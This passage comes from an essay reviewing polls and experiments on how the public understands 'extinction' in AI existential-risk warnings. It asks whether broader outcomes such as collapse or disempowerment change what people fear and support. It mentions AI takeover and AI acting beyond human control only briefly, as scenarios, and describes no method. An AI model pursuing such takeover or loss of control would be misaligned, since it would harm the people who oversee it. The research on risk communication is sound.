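Her range now starts at the correct central estimate, and the number she heard is the top of the correct range.

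## What the public takes the words to mean, and whether the difference matters to it

Calling existential catastrophe "extinction" is harmless only if people would draw the same conclusions from the exact wording. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group that there is a one in six chance of extinction and another that there is a one in six chance of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia, then comparing what each group fears and supports. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Rethink Priorities noted in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that it was unclear how the effects of warnings about extinction compare with those of warnings about severe harm in general.

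### Polls with different wordings

Polls that ask about several outcomes come closest to showing what the public takes the words to mean. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought a loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity. Those people evidently don't equate the two, and a speaker who used "extinction" for both would misinform them.

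The exact size of that gap is weak evidence, because poll results differ by as much even when the wording is identical. Benton's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in 2023, compared with the 59% of adults that Rethink Priorities estimated that summer. In the same poll of voters, 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76% believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The differences between these two figures and the 70% don't isolate the effect of a word, because the two questions were about what AI could do, while the sentence was about what the world should do.

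The form of the answer can matter even more. In the spring of 2023, when Rethink Priorities offered people a set of verbal options, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead, and the median was 15%. If opinions had stayed the same, at least 16% of Americans would both call extinction "not at all likely" and put the chance at 15% or more. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. About twice that share had told YouGov seven months earlier that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven months.

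Questions about concern are harder still to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A comment on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that a similar YouGov question is unclear about whether respondents should factor in how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still say she is very concerned, because it would be so bad. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoids this problem by using separate sliders for the likelihood of extinction and its impact.

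Concern also depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about that outcome in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups were asked about the same outcome, so the wording can't explain why their levels of concern diverged.

### Experiments with extinction stories

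Critics of the 2023 statement often complained that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

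The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly did not change. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

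That is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not distract people from immediate harms in the minutes afterward, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. It also doesn't show whether talk of extinction distracts people from permanent disempowerment, which was not among the immediate harms.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Some packets described AI systems in human terms, others did not, and a "Doomsday" packet emphasised severe risks to society. The experiment can't isolate the effect of a word, because the "Doomsday" packet had a different subject from the rest.

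In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with a physicist and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the median estimate for "extinction or severe disempowerment" rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. The people who had known only a little also gained more confidence in their answers than others did. The survey had no control group, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker, but the results suggest that warnings most influence the people who know least about what the estimates cover.

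### Whether people put extinction in a class of its own

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the public a version of Parfit's thought experiment, which compares peace with two catastrophes. The smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, instead of Parfit's 99%, and the larger killed everyone. Only some participants were told that humanity could recover from the smaller one. Participants were then asked which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80% dying, or from 80% to everyone. People who chose the second step find extinction uniquely bad. The table shows the percentage who chose it, among participants who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

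| What participants considered | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same catastrophes among zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People becoming sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| A wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

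Most people did not judge extinction uniquely bad unless they were told that survivors would have a wonderful future. More people judged it uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, or sterilized people instead of killing them, although the effect of sterilization in the American sample was not quite statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and neglect the long-term consequences.

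This partly supports the use of "extinction" as a simplification. Most people would presumably think an unrecoverable collapse that killed nearly everyone was almost as bad as extinction, so using one word for both would hardly mislead them. But someone who judges a catastrophe by its victims has much less reason to put an AI takeover that kills no one in the same category. The usual argument for doing so is that humanity loses its future either way, and most participants neglected that consideration. Schubert and colleagues did not ask about a takeover, but their results suggest that much of the public would think permanent disempowerment far less bad than extinction.

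Ord's figure also leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers, and the public would care about those. Most participants who were given no further prompt thought that a catastrophe killing 80% of people would be more than half as bad as extinction, with peace as the baseline.

### Why extinction warnings have not mobilised people

Few people who think AI is likely to cause extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. About 7% of that group, or about 2% of all voters, also ranked AI among their top two issues. That 7% is only slightly higher than the 6% of all voters who did.

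In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) try to explain why warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. They work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI might cause extinction, but propose campaigning on things people already worry about, hoping that the resulting regulation will also reduce the larger risks.

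Their best evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The test included three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall and existential risk last, but among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

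A test like this ranks messages against each other. It doesn't show that the messages about existential risk had no effect, or that the ones about jobs would have led anyone to sign a petition. It also doesn't show that the word "extinction" was the problem, since the competing messages were about other subjects.

To explain the ranking, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

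Avoidance of death looks like the weakest of these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that news of suicides linked to chatbots led to far more internet searches than AI extinction did. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a successful attempt to mobilise the public. The lack of a personal connection is a more plausible explanation, but it would apply at least as much to "the loss of humanity's potential". So a campaigner who switched to the accurate term would probably not attract more people.

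### Three decisions a hearer might make

Someone who takes "a one in six chance of extinction" literally may later learn that the figure includes outcomes people could survive. Whether she should then change her mind depends on what she was trying to decide.

A reader who took a one-in-six existential risk as a threat to her own life should probably be less afraid, because the figure includes outcomes that might never kill her, such as a surveillance state or a peaceful takeover. But even if extinction makes up half of that risk, or one in twelve, she shouldn't simply halve her fear, because the other half includes a collapse that could also kill her.

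There may be little public fear to correct. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 68% of Americans worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives, although half put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. At least 18% must therefore have put the chance that high while worrying little or not at all.

A person deciding whether to support regulation will rarely have reason to change her answer when she learns that half of the figure covers outcomes that people survive. Even if she gives those outcomes no weight, the benefit she expects only halves, so a rule that had seemed worth ten times its cost would still be worth five times as much. The correction matters more to someone who was nearly undecided between two policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and a person who had narrowly favoured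 stopping it at a risk of one in six might settle for slowing it at one in twelve.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30%. One in six and one in twelve are both below that, so the correction wouldn't change whether a typical respondent thought preventing extinction should be the highest priority.

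In a later experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a risk to a city of a million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Halving Ord's estimate from one in six to one in twelve could matter to people with a threshold of 9.5%, because it moves the estimate below their threshold. But lowering the threshold had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems. On a scale from −3 to +3, the averages were 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it. If people's priorities don't follow their own stated thresholds, halving the estimate probably won't change those priorities much either.

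Support for regulation is also broader than fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% wanted the standards without that concern.

A warning that also mentioned loss of control might win over a few of the people who disagreed with the 2023 statement. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 31.2% of the sample disagreed with it. When asked why, 23.4% of those who disagreed, or only about 7% of the whole sample, said that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them added that it needed careful monitoring for other reasons.

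The correction should most affect her choice of safeguards. Suppose the risks are 8% for extinction and 8% for a permanent dictatorship, and that a government's plan to put all powerful AI under its own command would halve the risk of extinction but raise the risk of dictatorship to 11%. A voter who thought the whole 16% was extinction would expect the plan to cut the danger to 8%. The total would actually fall only to 15%, and if she thinks dictatorship is about as bad as extinction, she might reasonably reject the plan.

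Many Americans would probably want to know this. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Other safeguards make sense either way. Independent audits and whistleblower protection, which Trippenbach and colleagues discuss, might expose a system that helps terrorists design a pathogen, or an executive's secret attempt to make an AI system obey only him.

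### Trust after a correction

Nobody seems to have measured how much trust a speaker loses when people learn that a "one in six chance of extinction" was an estimate of something broader. Researchers could easily test this by showing people Leigh's version of the figure, correcting it for half of them a week later, and asking everyone how much they trust him and whether they still support the same safeguards.

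So far, the only evidence on whether the difference matters to the public is anecdotal. When Sandman played down the damage from the Global Priorities Project's mistake in 2016, he was judging its argument and had no data on its readers. Schneier became warier of group statements, but he mostly blamed himself. Newcomers to the subject may react more strongly than either specialist. Those at Harvard became more worried and more confident within about an hour, and few of them would have known enough to question an inflated figure.
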